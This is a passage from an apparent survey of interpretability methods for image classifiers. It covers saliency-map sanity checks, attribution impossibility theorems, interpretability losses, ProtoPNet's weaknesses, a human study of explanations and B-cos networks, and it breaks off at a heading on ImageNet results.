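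Integrated gradients gave a mixed result when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's top layers. The signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but their ranking by absolute size stayed similar and the picture still showed a recognisable bird. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies an averaged gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, even random gradients reproduce a noisy copy of the image, so a viewer who looks only at the outline cannot tell a trained network from a random one.

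Convolution has a similar effect on its own. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter followed by ReLU, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine positions around it are active. That pattern is constant in a patch of plain sky and changes where the sky meets a roof, so the map traces edges even before training. Adebayo and colleagues found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

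*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome depends on the images. If a photograph has one prominent object, a trained and an untrained network may both yield a map of that object, and the trained network's map may still be right. The paper therefore uses images with several objects, where the label depends on only one. For example, one network learns to name the shape in an image and another to name the digit. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and the maps differed visibly from those of a random network. These results give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

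The objection weakens the case for discarding guided backpropagation, but the original failure still matters to anyone who uses ordinary photographs. The multi-object design is also a better test, because the experimenter knows which object the map should highlight. Passing any such test is only a minimum requirement, because both of the 2018 tests would be passed by a meaningless pattern of dots computed from the weights, as long as it changed completely whenever a weight changed.

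Researchers still use the randomisation test, including on more recent designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a classifier that works on image patches and produces its own maps. Randomising the layers left little similarity between the original and new maps in how they ranked the regions, though the similarity was rather higher by another measure of correlation.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

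Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can be used to predict if the output will rise or fall when one input feature increases slightly. A rejected loan applicant might want to know this about income. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

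An example with a single feature shows the problem. The baseline is 0 and the real input is 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. Yet raising x slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The plain gradient at x = 1 does differ between the models, at 1 for A and −2 for B.

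The general theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the example and that the baseline includes values outside a small neighbourhood of it, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are. Changing a model's behaviour outside the neighbourhood can then give the attribution any value, while its behaviour near the example stays the same.

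To state the conclusion, let sensitivity be the worst-case probability that the analyst reports a fall when raising the feature does lower the output. Let specificity be the worst-case probability that the analyst reports a rise when it does raise the output. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always reporting a fall gives 1 and 0. For every complete and linear method,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

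which is no better than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the worst-case result matters in practice, rather than only for models that training never produces. For a very simple family of curves with random coefficients, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the attributions by slightly changing one feature at a time. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. On simple tabular data, gradients and other local methods could do better. On images, every method was close to chance, although this was a severe test because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people read heat maps by region.

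Even with these theorems, integrated gradients correctly divides up the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, which is enough for an analyst who wants exactly that division. But it is a mistake to read the number as a forecast of what a small change will do. The theorems also don't cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient detects whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on altered inputs, which occlusion already does in some form.

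More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a multiple of another. The proof has passed a computer check in the proof language Lean. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on centimetres, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on inches. A complete ranking, which puts every pair of features in order, must either change from run to run or be wrong about one of the models. An analyst can still rank the features for a single trained network, but would be mistaken to present that ranking as a fact about the data.

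### When visualised features mislead

Feature visualisations had no comparable test until Geirhos and colleagues devised one. They used the class units in the last layer of InceptionV1 because it is clear what each one detects. If the visualisation of the cat unit shows what the network responds to in real cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

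The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the artificial cat resembled real cats about as little as a photograph of a pizza does. The score rose only in the last third. Some mismatch in the early layers is harmless, since an artificial image can have odd colours and textures, but the mismatch in the middle layers is harder to dismiss because units there respond to object parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

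They also prove a limit on what a unit's extremes reveal about its other activations. Suppose a visualisation gives the images that produce the unit's highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. Guessing the midpoint of the two values for every other image will never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. The same cat picture could produce the highest activation in two units, one that responds strongly to most cats and another that responds only to near copies of that picture. Even knowing that a unit's activation never falls as any pixel gets brighter would not remove the problem. A better guarantee requires very strong assumptions, for example that the unit is a straight-line function of a single input.

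This is also a statement about guarantees, and a particular trained unit may behave much more regularly. Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualisations are useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They suggest always looking at real images that activate the unit as well. They also show that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images, so an outside auditor should not rely on the visualisations.

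### How the family scores

All these methods get a tick for discriminability in Zhang and colleagues' table as long as nobody rebuilds the network. Any method that leaves the network unchanged also leaves its accuracy unchanged, even one that ignores the network, such as an edge detector. The explanation is a separate calculation that training doesn't check, so a network can classify 98% of its images correctly and still come with a wrong explanation for every one of them.

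| Method | What it requires | Cost in accuracy | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Weights and gradients | None | A guess about what excites a unit most |
| Input gradient | Gradients | None | The effect of a very small change |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients and a baseline | None | A division of the score difference from the baseline |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | None | The effect of covering one patch |
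| CAM | Pooling and one linear layer at the end | None, or 2.2 to 8.5 points if rebuilt | An exact division of the score over the last feature maps |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and a convolutional layer | None | An approximate map of the positive evidence |

This family of methods imposes few restrictions. None of them needs concept labels, and only CAM may require retraining. A network rebuilt for CAM belongs with the converted networks, even though it would fall under the table's single row for visualisation.

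Heat maps also provide neither disentangling nor semantic explanations, the two entries left blank in the table. Class activation maps add the responses of all the filters together, so they cannot show whether the same filter responded to a cat's head and its legs.

Faithfulness has no single score, because each method can be right about one kind of change and wrong about another. Madsen and colleagues argue that attributions often measure sensitivity to small changes rather than the effect of changes people care about. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) find that changing a network's internal parts and measuring the effect narrows the gap between a post-hoc explanation and the model's real computation.

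A heat map is therefore most useful for deciding what to change. In the lipstick case, a map that highlighted the eyes would suggest pasting in another mouth. Experiments like this give stronger evidence than a heat map about one part of one network. Gao and colleagues caution that the results are so detailed that they are hard to combine into an account of how the whole model behaves.

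## Training with an added interpretability loss

A heat map does nothing about a filter that responds to both heads and legs. To change what the filter learns, one can add a second term to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × interpretability loss,

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The term needs a formula that a computer can evaluate on every image, so "easy to understand" has to become something measurable, such as "active in only one place". A network can then score well on the formula without becoming any easier to understand.

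### Templates and the mask

In the interpretable CNN of Zhang and colleagues, the ideal feature map for a part detector has one compact patch of activity where the part is and nothing elsewhere. The part could be anywhere, so an n × n feature map has n² templates, one centred on each position μ. The template's value at position (i, j) is

T(i, j) = τ × max(1 − β × (steps from (i, j) to μ) / n, −1),

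counting steps horizontally and vertically. Zhang and colleagues set β to 4 and τ to 0.5/n², which only fixes the scale. On an 8 × 8 map, leaving out τ, the template is 1 at its centre, 0.5 one step away, 0 at two steps, −0.5 at three and −1 from four steps onwards. One further template has the value −τ everywhere and stands for images that don't contain the part.

The network uses the templates as masks whenever it processes an image. It finds the filter's highest activation, multiplies the feature map by the template centred there, and sets negative results to zero. Suppose a filter has an activation of 6 on a cat's head and 5 on its legs, five steps away. If we leave out τ again, the head activation stays at 6, while the leg activation becomes −5 and is then set to 0, so later layers never receive it. The network masks every image this way, including images of other animals, because masking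 happens before the network classifies the image.

The filter still responds to legs, and the mask only deletes the weaker response afterwards. The loss is meant to change the filter itself.

### The loss as mutual information

The loss first measures how well a feature map x fits a template T:

score(x, T) = sum over all positions of x(i, j) × T(i, j)

p(x | T) = exp(score(x, T)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over the feature maps of all the training images, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues chose, all n² + 1 templates are equally likely beforehand. The loss for one filter is then

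loss = −MI(X; T) = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x | T) log [p(x | T) / p(x)],

where the outer sum is over templates and the inner one over feature maps. MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing the feature map reduces uncertainty about the template. It is high when each map clearly fits one template and not the others. Training lowers losses, hence the minus sign.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss splits into three parts:

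loss = −H(T) + H(part present or absent | X) + Σ p(present, x) H(position | x).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(T) is constant, so training can only reduce the other two terms. The category entropy is high if a feature map leaves it unclear whether the image shows the filter's animal. If the "absent" template and one position each have a probability of 0.5, there is one bit of uncertainty, all of it about category. The position entropy is high if a map has several peaks. If the templates centred on the head and the legs each have a probability of 0.5, the one bit of uncertainty is entirely about position.

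The algorithm assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most, so nobody has to specify which animal a filter should detect. On images of that category, the loss raises the filter's activations near the peak and lowers those further away. On other images, it lowers all of them.

The method relies on several assumptions about objects. Zhang and Zhu write that a filter active in many places is more likely to detect a texture than a part. The loss therefore discourages texture filters, even when a texture is good evidence, as a zebra's stripes are. A cat's left and right eyes may need separate filters. In a longer paper, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) also assume that each image contains a single object and that categories share no parts, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye count as different parts. They expect accuracy to suffer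 when there are many categories, because the categories have to divide the filters between them. VGG-16's top layer has 512 filters, which is about 85 per category for six animal categories but only about one for every two categories when there are 1,000.

### What made the peaks more stable

The 2019 paper includes controls that help separate the effect of the loss from those of the other changes. This table shows location instability, the variation in the distance between a filter's peak and landmarks such as the head, for networks that distinguish one animal from everything else. The dataset is Pascal VOC Part, which marks the body parts of six animals.

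| Network | Ordinary | Extra ordinary layer | Mask, no filter loss | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

(The 2017 paper gives figures about 1.4 times as large for the same comparison. That is the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, so the two papers probably scaled the distances differently.)

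VGG-16's instability fell from 0.139 to 0.096. About a third of that drop comes from adding an extra ordinary layer, and the rest comes from the mask. Adding the filter loss made VGG-16's score slightly worse and improved the others by 0.001 or 0.002. These figures are for the top layer. Its filters receive maps that a mask has already reduced to one patch each, so the loss probably has little further effect.

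The loss matters more one layer down, where VGG-16's instability was 0.139 without either change, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both the mask and the loss. On a dataset of thirty animals, the figures were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118, so the loss accounted for three quarters of the improvement there.

Zhang and colleagues also measured, before applying the mask, what share of a filter's activation falls inside the region the mask keeps. In VGG-16 the share was 0.370 without the filter loss and 0.566 with it. On a 14 × 14 map with β at 4, that region covers at most 25 of the 196 positions, so a filter active equally everywhere would score about 0.13. The loss concentrates the activation, but 43% still falls outside the region, where the mask removes it, so the masked maps make the filters look more concentrated than they are.

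The same applies to the overlap score for object parts, which rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues computed it on masked maps, and masking a map down to one compact patch makes it more likely to match a compact body part well. The gains were also uneven. VGG-S's average rose from 0.257 to 0.390, but its score for sheep fell from 0.287 to 0.251.

Location instability is close to what the method trains for. The loss rewards a filter for having one peak, and the metric measures how stable the peak's position is. A filter that peaked sharply on the head in one photograph and on the tail in the next would still satisfy the loss, because the position entropy depends on one feature map at a time, but it would have high location instability. Even so, a low score is weaker evidence than it would be from a test unrelated to the loss. A useful baseline would be the score of a hypothetical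 filter that always peaks in the centre of the picture. Such a filter detects nothing, but the distance from its peak to the head might vary fairly little because Zhang and colleagues cropped the photographs around the animals.

### Accuracy fell on one task and rose on another

The next table compares ordinary and interpretable networks on the same dataset. An error ratio above 1 means the interpretable network made more mistakes.

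| Network | One animal against everything else | Error ratio | Six animals, softmax loss | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 96.82% → 94.17% | 1.8 | 81.93% → 88.03% | 0.66 |
| VGG-S | 97.74% → 95.47% | 2.0 | 78.15% → 86.13% | 0.63 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66% → 95.39% | 3.4 | 89.71% → 91.60% | 0.82 |

On the first task, VGG-16 with the mask but no filter loss apparently reached 97.02%. The mask and the extra layer would then account for half of its lost accuracy and the filter loss for the other half. For someone who wants only stable peaks in the top layer, masked VGG-16 without the loss is the better choice. The other networks don't follow this pattern. Adding the loss to the masked network raised accuracy from 93.13% to 94.17% for VGG-M and from 93.83% to 95.47% for VGG-S. None of these figures has a reported spread over random seeds, so differences of about a point may be noise.

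Accuracy rose when the networks had to tell six animals apart. One suggested reason is that clearer filters help early in training. Zhang and colleagues also argue that interpretable filters suit the parts of a category better than the noise in random images, which fits the drop in accuracy on the task with random images as negatives. But this explanation remains untested, and the interpretable networks' extra convolutional layer could also explain the rise. The 2019 paper trains ordinary networks with an extra layer but reports only their location instability, not their accuracy. It also gives no six-animal accuracy for the mask without the loss. Training all four versions on the six-animal task, with several seeds each, would show whether the rise comes from the extra layer, the mask, the loss or some combination.

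The ordinary networks may also have been weak baselines. In another version of the task, the network gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each of thirty animals, and the reported accuracy is the average over those answers. If each image shows one animal, answering "no" every time is right 29 times out of 30, or 96.67%. The interpretable version of VGG-M scored 97.99%, clearly better than the ordinary version's 96.73%, but the ordinary version was barely more accurate than answering "no" every time.

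The interpretability loss can improve individual filters while making the whole network less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the highest activation of one filter separates birds from random images. The average over VGG-16's filters rose from 72.1% to 82.4%, but the full network's accuracy on its bird task fell from 98.91% to 96.51%, because the ordinary network combined its weaker filters more successfully. The interpretable networks were also slightly easier to fool with deliberately altered images, as the alteration needed was about 20% smaller for VGG-M and 4% smaller for VGG-16.

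None of these results covers residual networks, which Zhang and colleagues left out here as they did when testing the explainer. Residual networks are a common design, so this is a large gap in the evidence.

### Training for and against class-selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did test residual networks, with a simpler loss. They asked whether units need to respond mainly to one class, a property that people often treat as a sign of meaning. For each unit they computed

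selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂ + ε),

where m₁ is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class, m₂ is its mean activation on all the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The training loss was

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity,

so a positive α encourages selective units, a negative α discourages them and α = 0 gives the paired baseline. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting. They applied the term to all the convolutional layers, though restricting it to the first three or the last three gave similar results.

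The main network was ResNet18, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. At α = 0, the baseline, it had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%, which is 0.96 times the baseline error. Accuracy returned to the baseline when selectivity reached 0.12, and it dropped seriously only when selectivity fell below about 0.10.

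Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy significantly even at the smallest positive α, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%. It also reduced accuracy in a smaller residual network and a network like VGG-16. Reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy in these two networks, but it did little harm. The VGG network lost about half a percentage point when its selectivity fell to a fifth of its original level.

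In the better-controlled experiment, pushing units towards single classes lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' category entropy also pushes each filter towards a single class, so class-specific filters are a less likely explanation for the higher accuracy in the six-animal result. The comparison is loose because they fine-tuned pretrained networks and changed only the top layers.

Class selectivity is also a poor proxy for interpretability. A unit that detects wheels responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it has low selectivity even though its meaning is obvious. Leavitt and Morcos note that a unit with some information about many classes has low selectivity. Their experiments show how much accuracy a network loses when its units are pushed to become class detectors, and training for other kinds of readable unit may reduce accuracy less. They limit their conclusions to CNNs that classify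 images.

### Penalising reliance on the wrong inputs

The losses so far make units easier to describe, but a network with perfectly clear filters could still detect lipstick by looking at the eyes. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, constrain the inputs that a network relies on instead. A person marks the input features that should not matter, and training penalises the gradient there:

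penalty = λ × Σ (Aᵢ × gᵢ)²,

where Aᵢ is 1 if the person marked feature i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and gᵢ is the gradient of the network's log-probabilities with respect to that feature. For the lipstick detector, the marks would cover the eyes. If the gradient at one marked pixel is 3, that pixel adds 9λ to the loss, and a gradient of 0 adds nothing.

Unlike the interpretable CNN, the penalty requires someone to identify and label the irrelevant features. Of the five criteria, it doesn't help with disentangling, since the units stay as mixed as before, or with semantic explanations, but it directly influences which features the network uses. It could raise accuracy on photographs in which eye make-up and lipstick no longer go together, but lower it on test images that share the training set's bias.

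A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, so the penalty can be zero while a marked feature still affects the output. Suppose eye make-up is measured on a scale where values below 0.4 add nothing to the lipstick score and values above 0.6 add 1. If every training photograph has a value near 0.1 or 0.9, the gradient is zero on all of them and so is the penalty, but changing the make-up from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the score by 1. A heat map based on plain gradients would also miss this, because it shows the same quantity that training has forced to zero. One can test for the dependence by pasting different eyes into the photograph and running the network again.

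### Satisfying the loss without becoming clearer

Other interpretability losses also have shortcuts. In Leavitt and Morcos's formula, a unit whose activation averages 0.01 on one class and exactly 0 on the rest has a selectivity of almost 1, though it hardly contributes to any decision. A network could therefore score well by keeping its activations close to zero. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos counted how often units were active. At α = 0.7, where accuracy had already fallen, most units still responded to at least 80% of the inputs. Dead units became more common in the smaller residual network as α rose, but further analysis showed that they did not explain the lost accuracy.

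When the loss discourages selectivity, a rotation like the one in Bau and colleagues' experiment could move the class signal from individual units into mixtures of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. On average, even these sums became less selective as the penalty grew, so the network had done more than rotate its signals. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best sums stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty, so the signal there may well have moved off the individual units. Leavitt and Morcos also compared whole layers using a measure that ignores rotation, and again the penalised networks differed from ordinary ones by more than a rotation.

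A network can lower the filter loss by scaling up a filter's activations, without making the filter any clearer. The probabilities in the loss depend exponentially on the activations, so larger activations look like greater certainty. If a feature map's scores for two otherwise equally likely templates differ by 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the uncertainty is 0.84 bits. Multiplying all the filter's activations by 10 raises the difference to 10 and reduces the uncertainty to less than 0.001 bits. Dividing the next layer's weights by 10 compensates for this, so the network gives exactly the same answers as before.

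Rescaling of this kind may have happened to some extent. In one VGG-16, the average peak activation on a filter's own category was 40.5 without the filter loss and 948.9 with it. But the ratio of activation on a filter's own category to activation on the others also rose, from about 3 to about 12, which uniform rescaling cannot produce. Rescaling does not affect location instability or IoU, since they depend only on where a filter's activations are highest. A researcher who wants to use the loss value as evidence should first bring every filter to the same scale.

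Many filters can also learn to detect the same part, because each filter has its own loss and nothing rewards variety. When Zhang and colleagues labelled the filters of a VGG-16 trained to recognise horses by body part, 75.0% detected the torso, 15.4% the head and 9.6% the feet. The average interpretability score across filters can then be excellent even if the layer distinguishes only a few parts. Bau and colleagues count unique detectors, which reveals the repetition.

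The hardest shortcut to detect arises because convolutional units receive input from large, overlapping areas of the image. In VGG-16, a unit in the original top convolutional layer can receive input from a square 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, and a unit in the added layer can receive input from the whole image. The pixels that strongly affect a unit cover a smaller area, but a filter's activation can still peak on the head with a strength that depends on the legs. The masked map would show one compact patch, the loss would be low and the peak's position would be stable, but the "head" filter would leak information about the legs.

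To detect that, the researcher has to change the legs in the photograph, leave the head alone and record whether the filter's activation changes. Measuring where the filter peaks is not enough. Covering the head should also lower the class score by about as much as switching off the head filters does. If the two effects differ widely, the label "head" does not describe what those filters contribute.

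## Building with prototypes or aligned layers

The interpretable CNN constrains individual filters, but its last layers can still combine the filters' outputs in any way that lowers the loss. Two other designs restrict how outputs are combined, so that each class score is a sum of terms a person can inspect. Each term measures how closely an image patch resembles a patch from the training set in a prototype network, or is one pixel's contribution in a B-cos network.

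### Scoring an image by resemblance

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. It begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary classifier, which turn a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 positions. Each position holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers describing the patch of image around it. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and each of the 49 positions, then computes

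similarity = log [(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)],

where ε is a tiny constant. The similarity is highest when the two lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Only the best-matching position counts. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get the class score.

Here is an invented case with three prototypes for one species of woodpecker and ε set to 0.0001:

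| Prototype | d² at the best position | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.2 | 5.53 |
| Wing | 0.05 | 3.04 | 1.0 | 3.04 |
| Foot | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

The woodpecker species scores 9.12, and the head supplies 61% of that. If no other species scores more than 7, the network classifies the bird as a woodpecker. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matched its prototype with a similarity of 6.50, and the similarity for the wing was 4.39. The real network has more terms to read, with ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species.

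### Three stages of training

The first stage trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, using

loss = classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost.

For each training image, the cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of its species. The separation cost is the negative of the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of another species. Lowering both costs pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all its patches away from prototypes of other species. The last layer stays fixed during this stage, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other.

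At this point a prototype is a list of numbers with no corresponding picture, so the second stage replaces it with the closest patch representation from a training image of the same species. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the top two class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per species, the scores must differ by about 14 points or more. A strong match adds only four to six points, so the guarantee covers only clear-cut images.

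The third stage retrains only the last layer, with a penalty on the weights between each prototype and other species. This pushes those weights from −0.5 towards 0, so the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

Chen and colleagues used only the species name for each photograph and a box around the bird for cropping, so the method doesn't need labels for heads or wings.

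### Accuracy on bird photographs

Chen and colleagues trained each ordinary network on the same cropped photographs as its prototype version and ran each experiment three times. The test images came from CUB-200-2011, the standard bird-species dataset.

| Convolutional layers from | Ordinary | ProtoPNet | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | 0.94 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | 0.88 |
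| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 1.18 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | 1.19 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 1.02 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 1.12 |

The standard deviations are 0.4 points or less, so most of these differences are larger than the noise between runs. The prototypes helped the two weakest networks and hurt the stronger ones. The best ProtoPNet scored 80.2%, which is 2.1 points below the best ordinary network (82.3%).

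Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a reader then has to look through thirty prototypes per species. The fair comparison would be with three ordinary networks combined in the same way.

### When the match means something else

The sum in the last layer is exact, but the similarity scores it adds are harder to interpret because the network compares image patches as lists of numbers. Two patches can have similar lists without looking alike to a person.

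Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues exploited this gap in two experiments in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). In the first, they changed the pixels in correctly classified bird images by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the stomach more strongly than it had matched the real head. All the altered images were still classified correctly, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

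An attacker has to craft that noise, so the second experiment is more worrying in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. The trained network found strong matches on compressed test images of those species. On the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same, the similarities dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The network had learned to use traces of compression, but its explanations still showed only pairs of bird patches. Adversarial training and more varied training images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy.

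Some shortcuts are visible in the prototypes. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a ProtoPNet trained on bird photographs with misleading patches deliberately added. The researchers picked a badly overfitted model and found that 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly showed the added patches, so a user could find and remove those prototypes. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, describes a prototype network for skin lesions that learned the coloured patches found only in photographs of benign lesions. A doctor can spot a coloured patch in a prototype but would probably miss a difference in image compression.

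The rectangle around a matched patch can also be misleading. ProtoPNet draws it by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and enclosing the top 5% of values. But a grid position in a deep network can receive input from far outside that rectangle, as with the "head" filters of the interpretable CNN. One benchmark in the survey measures this by altering the background and recording how much the prototype's activation changes. A large change means the network was relying on something outside the rectangle.

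Elhadri and colleagues list further problems: a match does not show whether colour, shape or texture caused it, different training runs produce different prototypes, and many prototypes are redundant. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) found that the original ProtoPNet often compares images using mostly the same part of the object. Zhang and colleagues' horse filters had the same fault, as three quarters of them detected the torso.

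### How people judged the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people catch a classifier's mistakes, in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (a decision tree whose branches test for prototypes), Grad-CAM heat maps and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions. The researchers used bird photographs because most people cannot name bird species, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

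In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column below covers images the network had classified correctly.

| Method | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference in points | Chose the right one of four |
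|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which an explanation makes a prediction seem right whether or not it is. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions is more informative than either rate alone, because someone who accepts everything would score 100% on both. ProtoPNet had the largest difference, but participants still rejected its errors no more often than they would have by guessing at random.

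Grad-CAM did much better than ProtoPNet in the four-way task. But when the network's prediction was wrong, Grad-CAM users found the correct species only 26.4% of the time, close to guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run that version for ProtoPNet, so only the first task compares the two methods on the network's mistakes.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matched region. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For ProtoPNet, the researchers found no significant relationship. Participants got 86.5% on a simple test of how a decision tree works, so poor understanding of such trees does not explain ProtoTree's results.

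Kim and colleagues simplified both prototype methods for their study. ProtoPNet users saw the matched patches without the scores and weights, while ProtoTree users saw the network's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves. A bird expert with the full explanation might do better. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test experts or real working conditions.

Participants also said how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. On average, they wanted 6.2 points for low-risk uses, 8.2 for medium-risk and 10.9 for high-risk. ProtoPNet's largest accuracy loss on birds, 3.5 points, is well below all three. But participants gave these answers after using explanations that had done little to help them find errors, so the figures measure how much people like explanations rather than how useful the explanations are.

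### Units that respond to direction

B-cos networks have no prototypes. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, instead changed the basic calculation inside every layer. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the products. Geometrically, the result is the length of x times the length of w times c, the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and computes

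output = (length of x) × |c|^B × (sign of c).

With B = 1, a B-cos unit is an ordinary linear unit. Böhle and colleagues mostly use B = 2, which makes the output shrink faster as the input and the weights become less aligned.

Suppose a unit with weights (0.8, 0.6) receives two inputs of length 5. The input (4, 3) points in the same direction as the weights, so c = 1 and the output is 5 for any B. The input (0, 5) has c = 0.6. A linear unit would output 3, but with B = 2 the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. For the unit to produce a large output, training has to turn its weights towards patterns that occur in the input. Böhle and colleagues chose a loss that rewards a large score for the correct class, which pushes the weights in every layer to align in this way.

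The explanation comes from writing the same formula another way:

output = (|c|^(B−1) × w) · x.

For any given input, the unit is a linear unit whose weights have been scaled by |c|^(B−1). For (0, 5), the scaled weights are 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.48, 0.36), and the two inputs contribute 0.48 × 0 = 0 and 0.36 × 5 = 1.8. A chain of linear steps is itself one linear step, so the whole network reduces to

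class scores = W(x) × x,

where the matrix W(x) depends on the image. Multiplying each pixel by its entry in W(x) gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score.

An ordinary ReLU network also reduces to a linear map for each image, given by its gradient. That map usually looks like noise, and it omits the biases, the constants that every layer adds. B-cos networks have no biases, and the pressure towards alignment makes the rows of W(x) resemble the object. Böhle and colleagues give the network each colour value twice, as r and as 1 − r, so that black pixels can also contribute to the score.

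As with integrated gradients, the division is exact but does not predict the effect of a change. Here, the reason is that changing the image also changes W(x). In the example, the first input of (0, 5) has a scaled weight of 0.48, so raising it by 0.1 would add 0.048 to the output if the weight stayed fixed. The output rises by 0.097, about twice as much.

### Accuracy and localisation on ImageNet

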